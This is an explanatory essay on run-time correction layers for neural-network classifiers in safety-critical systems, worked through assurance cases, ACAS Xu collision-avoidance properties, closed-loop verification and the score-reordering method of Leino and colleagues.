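# Run-time correction of classifiers in the assurance cases of safety-critical systems

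## Classifiers in safety-critical systems and the assurance case

Run-time correction is a way to make a learnt classifier safer without rebuilding it. A separate component, the run-time layer, checks the classifier while the system operates, and changes, replaces or withholds any output that breaks a safety rule or looks unreliable. The technique matters most where a wrong output can injure someone, as in aircraft, cars, trains and medical devices. Developers often have to convince a regulator that such a system is acceptably safe before anyone uses it, and in many industries they do so with a structured document called an assurance case. How much a run-time layer can strengthen the assurance case depends on what the classifier does, how it fails, and what the developers have already established in the rest of the case.

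### From class scores to hazards

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a camera image, and computes a number for each class, called the class score or logit. It normally outputs the top class, the one with the highest score. If a network that reads road signs gives "stop" a score of 4.1, "give way" 3.8 and "speed limit 30" −2.0, it outputs "stop", though a small change in the scores would change the output to "give way". Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. These examples largely take the place of a written specification, since nobody writes down rules for recognising a stop sign.

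The scores are not probabilities. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* that multiplying every score by ten would not change the network's classifications. They treat the order of the scores, which ranks the classes from most to least likely, as more important than their values.

A misclassification causes harm only when another part of the system acts on it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe how this can happen in a self-driving car. A detector draws a box around each object in the camera image, and a classifier labels the object. The labels go into a database with information from other sensors, and a decision component uses the database to control the brakes, accelerator and steering. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a give-way sign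 may enter a junction without stopping. A correct label can also lead to harm. If the car applies a sign meant for traffic leaving the motorway to its own lane, it may brake hard on the main carriageway. How likely and how serious each error is depends on the vehicle and where it drives, so a safety claim has to consider the classifier as part of the system.

### ACAS Xu

Much of the research on run-time layers uses the same example, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu, or ACAS Xu. It belongs to a new family of collision-avoidance systems, of which it is the version for unmanned aircraft, and it advises an aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn away from another (the intruder). Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, set out its horizontal logic. Seven quantities describe an encounter:

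- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The system can issue five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn, "weak left" and "weak right" mean a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" mean a turn of 3.0 degrees per second. The system has one second to compute each new advisory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that a wrong advisory can send the aircraft towards the intruder.

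The original design uses a lookup table and no machine learning. Its engineers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choices under uncertainty, and solved the model offline. The table stores the solution as a score for every advisory at every point of a seven-dimensional grid. In flight, the system finds the nearest grid point and picks the advisory with the best score. The table in Julian and colleagues has 120 million grid points with five scores each. These 600 million scores take up over 2 GB, even after the designers thinned the table by a factor of 180.

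Other sources, such as Pagetti (2023), give 4 GB. Christensen and colleagues give over 2 GB for the table and at least 4 GiB for the memory needed to embed the system. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) uses five tables of 944 MB each, or 4.7 GB in all, each with nearly 90 million grid points. The sources probably describe different editions of the table. Either size is too large for the older avionics that Julian and colleagues had in mind, for which they wanted to stay below 120 MB.

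Their proposal was to replace the table with 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time to lost vertical separation and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as input and outputs five scores. The whole array needs less than 3 MB. (In the published networks the lowest score marks the best advisory. Leino and colleagues reverse this, so that the highest score wins as in other classifiers.)

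The scores below the top one also matter here because the sensors are imperfect. The system considers several possible states of the encounter, weights the scores in each state by that state's probability, and picks the advisory with the highest total. In an invented example, "clear of conflict" scores 2.0 and "strong left" scores 1.8 in a state with probability 0.6, while in a state with probability 0.4 they score −3.0 and 1.5. "Clear of conflict" is the top class in the likelier state, but its weighted total is 0 and that of "strong left" is 1.68, so the aircraft turns left.

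Engineers can compare an ACAS Xu network exhaustively with the table, which gives the right answer at every grid point. This makes ACAS Xu an unusually easy case in one respect, since no such table exists for road signs.

### Why test accuracy does not settle safety

The usual measure of a classifier is its test accuracy, the share of examples held back from training that it classifies correctly, which counts all errors alike. When Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the lookup tables point by point, the networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99% of the states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70% of the states that call for a turn. Since "clear of conflict" covers a large part of the grid, a network can have good overall accuracy and still perform poorly in the encounters the system exists to handle. Some of the mismatch may come from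 the difference between editions of the table, so these percentages are better evidence that the pattern exists than of its size. The pattern is milder in the work of Julian and colleagues. Their single large network disagreed with the table at 2.02% of all grid points, and the better method in their comparison of training methods preserved 90 to 94% of the turning advisories.

The number of errors is also a poor guide to their effect. Julian and colleagues tested their networks in millions of simulated encounters and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision. Despite its departures from the table, the large network lowered that probability from 1.546 to 1.272 in ten thousand, apparently because it interpolates more smoothly between grid points. The first array of 45 small networks also approximated the table well in plots of its advice, but it raised the probability by a quarter,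 from 1.472 in ten thousand for an updated table to 1.846. Two changes to the training then lowered it to 1.451.

Suppose, then, that testers count the dangerous failures directly, and see none. How much have they learnt? Let $p$ be the true probability of failure in a trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim that the failure rate is below $p$ with 95% confidence, the run must be long enough that a system with rate $p$ would survive it no more than one time in twenty:

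$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to support | Failure-free trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A single failure during the run raises the number of trials required from about $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$, and the count starts again if the network is retrained, because a retrained network is a new function. Independent trials are also hard to obtain. A one-minute encounter may produce sixty advisories, but they all arise from the same geometry and provide much less evidence than sixty independent trials.

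*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for proving properties of neural networks, mentions 1.5 million simulated encounters as an earlier basis for certifying ACAS Xu. By the formula above, that many encounters without a failure would support a claimed failure rate of about two in a million at best. The paper instead judges them insufficient because the networks accept continuous inputs and can give a faulty advisory at an untested point between tested ones.

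The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use, so three thousand faultless trials in daylight do not support a claim about driving at night. Engineers call the conditions for which they design a system its operational design domain. For ACAS Xu, this is a set of ranges for the input quantities. For a camera on a public road, it includes weather, glare, dirt and damaged signs. Paterson and colleagues accept that no data set can contain every possible input.

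### The assurance case

Test results therefore have to be combined with other evidence, and an assurance case explains why all of it together is enough. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes an assurance case as an argument that justifies a claim about a system using evidence about its design, development and behaviour in tests. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. Rushby considers the explicit argument the main novelty, since standards essentially specify only the evidence that a developer must produce.

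Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for the safety cases of autonomous systems, define the main parts. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can bear on each one directly; a claim that the developer asserts without support is an assumption. The evidence consists of facts, such as test logs or proofs, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from them to the claim. To these Paterson and colleagues add the context, the stated conditions outside which the argument does not hold. A defeater is a reason why some step might fail. An invented case for the road-sign classifier fits in five lines:

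- Claim: the classifier misreads fewer than one stop sign in 1,000.
- Context: this camera, on dry roads in daylight, in one country.
- Argument: 2,995 independent trials without a failure support that rate with 95% confidence.
- Evidence: a log of 3,000 approaches to stop signs, with no misreading.
- Defeater: the test car visited only 40 junctions, so the approaches were not independent.

This is an undercutting defeater, which gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. A rebutting defeater would give a reason to believe the opposite, such as a second log in which the classifier misread ten signs out of 1,000.

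The developer must address any defeater. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the developer can defeat it, mitigate it, or perhaps accept it as a residual doubt after some reworking of the system or the case. Here the developer could send the car to 3,000 different junctions or narrow the claim to the 40 familiar ones. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter assurance cases, asks developers to search for defeaters systematically and record the ones they have answered, to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency of people who build a case to look for reasons to believe it.

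The 95% in the example accounts only for random variation in the trials, not for doubt about the 40 junctions, and there is no settled method for combining the two. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculus of confidence "very much a research topic" and expect that in many situations assessors will judge whether the remaining doubts are significant. *Assurance 2.0* also leaves practitioners to set thresholds for how much doubt is tolerable in their particular system.

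Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Standards and regulations now require them in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control, among other fields, and Paterson and colleagues have extended the method to learnt components as AMLAS. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists developers, regulators and auditors among the readers of a safety case. Developers use it to show that they took the risks into account in design and testing, regulators check it before they approve the system, and auditors hold the owner to it as versions change.

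### Three kinds of run-time layer

When the evidence about a classifier is too weak to support the claim, the developer can add a run-time layer and base the assurance argument on the two together. The layer can correct a suspect output. The one built by Leino and colleagues reorders class scores that break a safety constraint, such as a rule against ranking "clear of conflict" first while an intruder approaches head-on. The layer can also switch to a fallback, a simpler component with its own assurance. In the "safety nets" that Christensen and colleagues study, the fallback is a stored extract of the lookup table, which supplies the output for every input on which the network disagrees with the full table. A third option is to reject the output. In the architecture of Bloomfield and colleagues, a monitor checks the system's environment, health and behaviour and starts a recovery action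 when it finds that the classifier can no longer be relied on.

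## Writing safety constraints for a classifier

A run-time layer needs a rule against which to check the classifier. Leino and colleagues write their rules as safe-ordering constraints, each of which pairs a condition on the input, $P$, with a requirement on the order of the class scores, $Q$. The condition has to be decidable, which means that a program can always work out whether a given input meets it. The requirement consists of comparisons such as $y_i < y_j$ (class $i$ scores lower than class $j$), joined by "and" and "or". A classifier $f$ satisfies the constraint at an input $x$ if

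$$P(x) \implies Q(f(x))$$

The constraint applies only to inputs that meet the condition. It can be written without "not" because Leino and colleagues rule out ties, so the opposite of $y_i < y_j$ is $y_j < y_i$.

Constraints that apply to the same input may conflict. Suppose one constraint requires class 1 to rank above class 0 whenever the input is at most 0.5, and another requires class 0 to rank above class 1 whenever the input is at least 0.5. No ranking satisfies both when the input is exactly 0.5, so whoever writes the constraints has to check that they can all be satisfied at once.

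### The ACAS Xu properties

*Reluplex* set out ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks should have. Nine of them are safe-ordering constraints, while the remaining one limits the value of a score, which comparisons between classes cannot express. One of the nine concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. If the highest score marks the best advisory, its condition and requirement are:

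$$P:\; 1500 \le \rho \le 1800 \,\land\, -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06 \,\land\, \psi \ge 3.10 \,\land\, v_{own} \ge 980 \,\land\, v_{int} \ge 960$$

$$Q:\; y_0 < \max(y_1, y_2, y_3, y_4)$$

- $\rho$ is the distance to the intruder, here 1,500 to 1,800 feet (about 460 to 550 metres).
- $\theta$ is the angle to the intruder, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- $\psi$ is the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's. At $\pi$ radians, about 3.14, the two aircraft fly in exactly opposite directions.
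- $v_{own}$ and $v_{int}$ are the speeds of the ownship and the intruder in feet per second.
- $y_0$ is the score of "clear of conflict", and $y_1$ to $y_4$ are the scores of the four turns.

The requirement holds if at least one turn outscores "clear of conflict", so it is shorthand for four comparisons joined by "or". The condition covers fewer cases than its description in words. Headings run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, so an intruder with a heading of −3.12 radians is also flying almost straight at the ownship, but the rule does not apply to it because the condition requires $\psi \ge 3.10$.

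A network can satisfy this rule and still give the wrong advice, for example when its top class is "weak left" but the lookup table's advice is "strong right". Leino and colleagues point out that many expert rules similarly forbid an output without naming the correct one, which the network still has to learn from examples.

A network can also choose the correct advisory and still violate a safety property. Another of the properties applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 km) and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 1,145 or more. If the previous advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" must not have the worst score. Leino and colleagues give the example of a network that scores "clear of conflict" at 100 and the four turns at 900, 300, 140 and 500, where the first turn is correct. The network's top class is accurate, but it violates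 the property because "clear of conflict" has the worst score.

*Reluplex* tested each property on the networks to which it applies:

| Situation | Requirement | Networks tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" within a fixed limit | 45 | Held on 41, no answer in time on 4 |
| The same, after a turn advisory | "Clear of conflict" not ranked last | 36 | Violated by 35 |
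| Intruder directly ahead, approaching | "Clear of conflict" not ranked first | 42 | Held on all |
| Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship | "Clear of conflict" not ranked first | 42 | Held on all |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" first | 1 | Held |
| Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" first | 1 | Held |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn first | 1 | No answer in time |
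| Large vertical separation, after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" first | 1 | Violated |
| Intruder nearby, after "weak right" | "Strong left" first | 1 | Held |
| Intruder far away, after "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" first | 1 | Held |

Leino and colleagues report that 36 of the 45 networks violate at least one property that applies to them. Nearly all of the violations concern the rule against ranking "clear of conflict" last when the intruder is distant and slow. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) counts 34 networks that break this rule, one fewer than *Reluplex*. *Reluplex* describes the behaviour as acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory and may therefore continue a turn when the intruder is far away. The count of 36 is thus poor evidence of how many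 networks are dangerous. The single violation after "weak left" is more informative, because it exposed an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table. This discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

### Robustness and consistency rules

Some rules require only that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged, a property called local robustness. Leino and colleagues take 500 such rules from a collision-detection task, in which a network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Each rule has a stored input $x_i$ and a radius $\varepsilon_i$:

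$$\|x - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_i \implies F(x) = F(x_i)$$

Here $F$ gives the network's top class, and the condition holds when every input quantity is within $\varepsilon_i$ of its stored value. With two classes, the requirement is a single comparison between their scores. The original network had a certificate for 328 of the 500 rules.

Such a rule requires the network to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood as it gives at the stored point, even if that answer is wrong. Choosing the radius also requires judgement. *Reluplex* tested five points on one ACAS Xu network and found that at one of them the advisory could change within a radius of 0.05, while at others it stayed the same out to 0.1. It concluded that engineers would have to set the acceptable thresholds individually.

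The third kind of rule concerns consistency among the classes. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, has 100 classes in 20 superclasses of five. For each superclass, Leino and colleagues require that if one member ranks first, the other four take the next four places. Each rule contains 475 comparisons, since all five members must outscore each of the 95 other classes. The rules could help a system that averages scores over several images and considers only classes that reach the top five in at least one of them. The system's final choice would then always share a superclass with the top class of at least one image.

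An ordinary network broke this rule on about 98% of inputs. A network that correctly recognises a shark may well rank a dolphin above a trout, so a violation is weak evidence of danger. Violations matter only if the component that receives the scores relies on the ranking below the top class.

### Whether the rules cover the hazard

A proof that a classifier satisfies its constraints supports a safety claim only if the constraints cover the dangerous situations. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) argues that the ten published properties are not enough for certification. The properties are local, and nobody has linked them explicitly to the standard that defines what ACAS Xu must do.

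The rule about an approaching intruder directly ahead shows how narrow the ten properties are. Its condition covers 300 feet of a 60,760-foot distance range, a small slice of each angle, and a fifth of each speed range. Together, that is about one part in 40 million of the network's input space. Volume is a crude measure, since some regions are far more dangerous or more common than others. Still, a network could satisfy this rule and behave badly almost everywhere else. The properties have lasted much better as a benchmark for software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses them, in 186 test cases with a time limit of 116 seconds each.

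Damour and colleagues propose to use the lookup table itself as the specification, since it is part of the standard. They divide the input space into boxes with the table's grid points at the corners. For each box, they ask whether every advisory that the network can give inside it is one that the table gives for that box:

$$\text{decisions}_{network}(box) \subseteq \text{decisions}_{table}(box)$$

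In 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, which the network must match. The other boxes lie on the boundary between advisories, and there the network may give any advisory the table gives for that box. Where the network fails this test, the design uses an extract of the table instead.

This is a much more complete specification than ten selected rules. Christensen and colleagues point out that if the table is the formal specification, checking that the network fully agrees with it checks all the requirements. They compare the network with the table at every grid point, whereas the boxes also cover the inputs between grid points.

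A network that matches the table can still allow collisions, because it inherits the table's weaknesses. In the simulations by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, some near mid-air collisions occurred even with the table. Some disagreements with the table are harmless, as the results for their large network showed. The assurance case by Damour and colleagues includes the defeater that standardised data may not be enough to show conformity. To answer it, they compare the behaviour of the network-based design with that of the table in simulated encounters.

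### From one decision to a whole encounter

All these rules concern a single run of the classifier, but a collision depends on a sequence of decisions and on how the aircraft respond. For example, the condition of the rule about an intruder directly ahead implies a closing speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. At that speed, aircraft 1,800 feet apart meet in less than 0.93 seconds, which is shorter than the one second between ACAS Xu advisories. In 0.93 seconds, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet, and a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Moving 500 feet aside at the same speed and turn rate takes about 4.4 seconds, during which the aircraft close by about 8,500 feet. If they are at the same altitude, the network therefore has to act long before this rule applies.

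The rule can fail to constrain even one advisory when the system weights scores by the probability of each possible state of the encounter. In an invented example, the sensors cannot tell whether the intruder is slightly to the left or to the right, and each has probability 0.5. "Clear of conflict" scores 5 in both states. "Strong right" scores 6 if the intruder is on the left and −10 if it is on the right, and the scores for "strong left" are the reverse. The weak turns score 0. One turn outscores "clear of conflict" in each state, as the rule requires, but the weighted total is 5 for "clear of conflict" and −2 for each strong turn, so the aircraft flies straight on. This can happen because the rule requires only that at least one turn outscore "clear of conflict" in each state, and that turn may differ between states. If the same turn had to outscore "clear of conflict" in every state,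 it would also have the higher weighted total.

Engineers have to analyse the closed loop to examine whole encounters, because each advisory changes the aircraft's position and so the network's next input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses this loop for the 45 networks under the favourable assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

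Bak and Tran worked backwards from every possible near mid-air collision. For each one, they computed where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, kept only the positions in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision, and repeated the step. If this process reached a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, the networks could steer from a normal start into a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the state of the encounter to a grid before each network ran, which gave 1,267,200 groups of collision states to trace back.

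The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding. In one encounter, a slow ownship began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but too late. In a more troubling one, the ownship was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. These networks had passed the test for an intruder directly ahead.

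Bak and Tran proved the system safe for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof covers only the version that rounds its inputs. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the search found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

Random testing would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft started at different altitudes and were losing vertical separation. The batches produced seven collisions in all, so at least 93 batches contained none. The study proves that dangerous encounters exist, but not that they are common in real airspace. It tested only the networks, so the lookup table may allow some of the same collisions.

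The rounding method works because the networks have few inputs. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, warn that it may not suit controllers with more inputs. They proposed a series of closed-loop tests of increasing difficulty and believed that the verification tools of the time could not handle the hardest, in which all the encounter's variables are free to vary.

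A rule that constrains each decision separately can protect a whole encounter if it is derived from a model of how the aircraft move. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) derives such a rule for a simplified system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending. It calls a state "safeable" for an advisory if the aircraft can follow the advisory until the next decision and still avoid a collision afterwards, by strengthening the manoeuvre or reversing it. If a state has such an advisory and the system chooses it, another will be available at the next decision, and so on until the encounter ends. The guarantee holds only if the aircraft move as the model assumes.

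This rule can be written as a safe-ordering constraint. Its condition is that a given advisory would leave no escape but another would leave one, and its requirement is that some other advisory outscore the first. Julian and colleagues split the check into 42,032 queries and found counterexamples in 3,957 of them, about 9%. To use the solver, they had to replace the curved boundaries of the unsafe regions with straight lines that slightly enlarge the regions, so some counterexamples may lie just outside the true regions. A run-time layer could use the curved boundaries directly, since it only has to check which side of them the current state is on.

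### Images and the missing condition

For ACAS Xu, a program can check a condition by comparing a few measured numbers with fixed limits. The equivalent rule for a car's camera might be that if a pedestrian is ahead, "clear road" must not be the top class. The input is now an array of pixel values, and the developer built the classifier to determine whether they show a pedestrian. If the run-time layer uses the same classifier to check the condition, a missed pedestrian makes the condition false, and the constraint does not rule out "clear road" in the very case where it should. A second image classifier could check the condition, but the rule would be only as dependable as that classifier, which would need its own assurance argument.

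The rules for CIFAR-100 avoid the problem by using the network's own top class as the condition. They can therefore detect an inconsistent ranking but not a consistent mistake. For example, a network satisfies them if it ranks the five kinds of fish above everything else in a photograph of a lorry. The condition in a robustness rule is the distance from a stored image, which a program can compute. But if the stored image shows a pedestrian, a photograph of the same pedestrian taken from one step to the side differs in thousands of pixel values and will usually fall outside the neighbourhood the rule covers.

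An independent sensor can supply part of the missing information. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can detect an object without recognising it. A developer could require that "clear road" not be the top class when the lidar detects something over a metre tall in the car's path within 30 metres. This condition is decidable, but it cannot justify a requirement to output "pedestrian", because the object may be a bollard. Spray from a lorry could also trigger the rule when the road is clear, and heavy rain may impair the camera and the lidar at the same time.

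Map data are useful for objects that stay in place, such as signs, but not for pedestrians. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the rule can require "stop" to outrank "give way". The rule will enforce the wrong answer if the road authority has replaced the sign since the last map update, or if an error in the car's estimated position makes it look up the wrong junction.

A rule can forbid labels that are physically implausible. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ as $1{,}000 \times H/Z$ pixels tall. If a box labelled "pedestrian" is 300 pixels tall and the object is 20 metres away, the object must be 6 metres tall, so the rule rejects the label. The calculation needs a reliable distance, usually from another sensor. The rule still accepts a signpost of human height mislabelled as a pedestrian, and it cannot find a pedestrian whom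 the detector missed, since there is no box to measure.

The layer can also compare successive images. A stop sign does not become a give-way sign in a tenth of a second, so a rule can require the top class to agree with most of the recent ones. The condition then depends on stored outputs, much as ACAS Xu uses its previous advisory as an input. But snow on a sign can cause the same error in every image, and the rule will not catch it. The rule also delays correct changes. If the car must see a new class in five images before accepting it, the delay at ten images a second is half a second, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels ten metres. That may be too far when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

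## Correcting an unsafe output

When a classifier's output breaks an applicable rule, a correction layer has to find another output that obeys it. Leino and colleagues reject the simpler option of raising an alarm and stopping for ACAS Xu, because an unmanned aircraft in the middle of an encounter still needs an advisory. Their layer comes after the network and uses the input and the class scores to rearrange those scores. It treats the network as a black box, so it works the same way regardless of the network's size or design.

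### How the layer chooses a new ranking

The layer tests the condition of every constraint on the current input. If the scores already meet the requirements of all the constraints that apply, it passes them on unchanged. Otherwise it takes five steps:

1. It joins the requirements that apply with "and".
2. It rewrites the result as a list of alternatives, each a set of comparisons joined by "and", so that meeting any one alternative is enough. Two constraints with four and two alternatives give a list of eight.
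3. It moves the alternatives that let the network's top class stay first to the front of the list.
4. It works down the list and draws each alternative as a graph, with an arrow from one class to another if the first must outrank the second. If the arrows form a cycle, as when A must outrank B, B must outrank C and C must outrank A, no ranking can meet the alternative, and the layer discards it. It keeps the first alternative without a cycle. If there is none, it abstains, which means that it gives no output.
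5. It lines up the classes in an order that respects the arrows and hands out the network's original scores in that order, highest first.

Many orders may respect the arrows, so the last step needs a further rule. The layer gives each class $j$ an adjusted value, which is the lowest original score among the class itself and all the classes that must outrank it, directly or through a chain of arrows:

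$$v_j = \min\{\,y_i : i = j \text{ or class } i \text{ must outrank class } j\,\}$$

It then sorts the classes by adjusted value, from high to low. If two values tie, the class with the shorter chain of arrows above it goes first. Any ordering that respects a graph's arrows is a topological sort. Leino and colleagues call theirs stable because it takes the network's own ranking into account and, in particular, keeps the network's top class first whenever the arrows allow it.

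### When the top class can stay

The network from the previous section gives "clear of conflict" a score of 100 and the four turns scores of 900, 300, 140 and 500. Under the rule, "clear of conflict" must not come last. There are four alternative ways to satisfy the rule, one for each turn that "clear of conflict" could outrank. If it outranked "weak left", "weak left" would no longer come first, so the layer moves that alternative to the back of the list. It then takes the next one, in which "clear of conflict" must outrank "weak right".

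In their worked example, Leino and colleagues then choose the order "weak left", "strong right", "clear of conflict", "weak right", "strong left". Assigning the original scores in this order, from highest to lowest (900, 500, 300, 140 and 100), gives the first corrected row below.

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's scores | 100 | 900 | 300 | 140 | 500 |
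| Corrected, worked example | 300 | 900 | 140 | 100 | 500 |
| Corrected, full sorting rule | 140 | 900 | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| Smallest possible change | 140 | 900 | 300 | 100 | 500 |

Leino and colleagues present their order only as a possible result, and the sorting rule in their appendix gives a different one. "Weak right" must now rank below "clear of conflict", so its adjusted value drops from 300 to 100. The two classes then tie, and "clear of conflict" goes first because no class is required to rank above it. Both corrected rows meet the ranking requirement and keep "weak left" on top.

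Neither makes the smallest change, which would be to swap the two lowest classes, "clear of conflict" and "strong left". The layer misses this solution because it stops at the first workable alternative. Its guarantee covers only the top class, so the layer may reorder the classes below more than necessary.

That matters for ACAS Xu, which adds up the scores from several possible states of the encounter, weighted by probability. Suppose the state above has probability 0.5, and a second state, also with probability 0.5, has scores of 870, 100, 200, 50 and 150. Before correction, "weak left" has a weighted total of 500 and "clear of conflict" has 485, so the aircraft turns. The full sorting rule raises the "clear of conflict" score in the first state from 100 to 140, which brings its total to 505, so the aircraft flies straight on. The final advisory changes even though the layer keeps the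 top class in each state. To protect the advisory, a developer would have to correct the weighted totals, using a condition that covers a set of possible states rather than one.

Confusing the direction of the scores can also cause errors. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) states the same rule for the original networks, where the lowest score marks the best advisory, so "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score. If a developer attached the version by Leino and colleagues to those networks without reversing the scores, the layer would prevent "clear of conflict" from being the best advisory when the intruder is distant and slow.

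### When the top class is forbidden

The harder case arises when no permitted ranking keeps the network's top class. Suppose an intruder approaches from directly ahead, so that at least one turn must outscore "clear of conflict", and the network gives these scores:

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's scores | 900 | 100 | 140 | 300 | 500 |
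| Corrected scores | 100 | 140 | 300 | 500 | 900 |

All four alternatives put a turn above "clear of conflict", so none can keep it first. The layer therefore takes the first alternative in the list, which puts "weak left" above "clear of conflict". The adjusted value of "clear of conflict" falls to 100, the score of "weak left", and the other values are unchanged. The new order is "strong right", "strong left", "weak right", "weak left", "clear of conflict", so the aircraft turns hard to the right.

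The network ranked "strong right" second. The rule permits this advisory, along with every other turn, but the calculation does not show that it is safe. If the intruder is slightly to the right of straight ahead, a left turn may be better. The only evidence for "strong right" is the network's ranking, and its second choice is less trustworthy than usual because it has just ranked a forbidden advisory first. The replacement is as safe as the rule itself only when the rule permits a single class, as when an intruder is near and approaching from the left and the rule requires "strong right" to rank first.

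The wording of a rule can also determine the replacement. Suppose a developer requires a strong turn to rank first and writes this as "strong left above all other classes, or strong right above all other classes". With the scores above, the layer takes the first alternative and turns the aircraft left. The developer could also have written "strong left above the three other advisories that are not strong right, or strong right above the three that are not strong left". The two versions are logically equivalent, because both require the top class to be a strong turn. But in the second version, the first alternative does not restrict "strong right", which keeps its score of 500. This is higher than the 300 of "strong left", so the aircraft turns right. Developers therefore have to test the replacements their constraints produce as well as the outputs they forbid. Leino and colleagues suggest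 that a future version could learn how to prioritise the alternatives.

Order matters in other correction methods too. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes CCN+, a layer that enforces logical rules among a network's outputs by adjusting them one at a time in a fixed order. For example, a network might report a cyclist but no road user, which breaks the rule that every cyclist is a road user. The layer adds "road user" if "cyclist" comes earlier in the order, but if "road user" comes earlier, it removes "cyclist". Either change satisfies the rule, but after the second the car no longer registers the cyclist. *PoSafeNet* (2026) measured a similar effect in a driving task with constraints for keeping the lane and avoiding obstacles. Swapping their priority sharply reduced the safety margins and led to more collisions, even though each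 constraint could be met on its own.

### What the layer guarantees

Write $\Phi(x, y)$ for the statement that the scores $y$ meet every constraint that applies to the input $x$, and $f^\Phi$ for the network $f$ with the layer attached. Leino and colleagues prove three properties for every input:

- Safety: if any scores $y$ satisfy $\Phi(x, y)$, then the corrected scores $f^\Phi(x)$ satisfy it.
- Abstention: the layer gives no output exactly when no scores satisfy $\Phi(x, y)$.
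- Transparency: if any scores that satisfy $\Phi(x, y)$ have the same top class as $f(x)$, then $f^\Phi(x)$ has that top class as well.

The first two follow from the graph. A ranking meets the constraints if and only if it meets at least one alternative in the list. No ranking can meet an alternative with a cycle, because a class would have to outrank itself. Without a cycle, the classes always have an order in which every arrow points from an earlier class to a later one. The sorting rule produces such an order because a class never has a higher adjusted value than a class that must outrank it, and the tie-break orders the two correctly if their values are equal. Since the scores are all different, assigning them to the classes in this order, from highest to lowest, gives a ranking that meets the alternative. The layer abstains only after every alternative has failed, and the fallback then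 determines what the system should do.

Transparency holds because the layer first tries the alternatives that let the top class stay first, which are those with no arrow pointing to it. If one of these has no cycle, the top class keeps its original score as its adjusted value. This value is higher than any other, so the class stays first.

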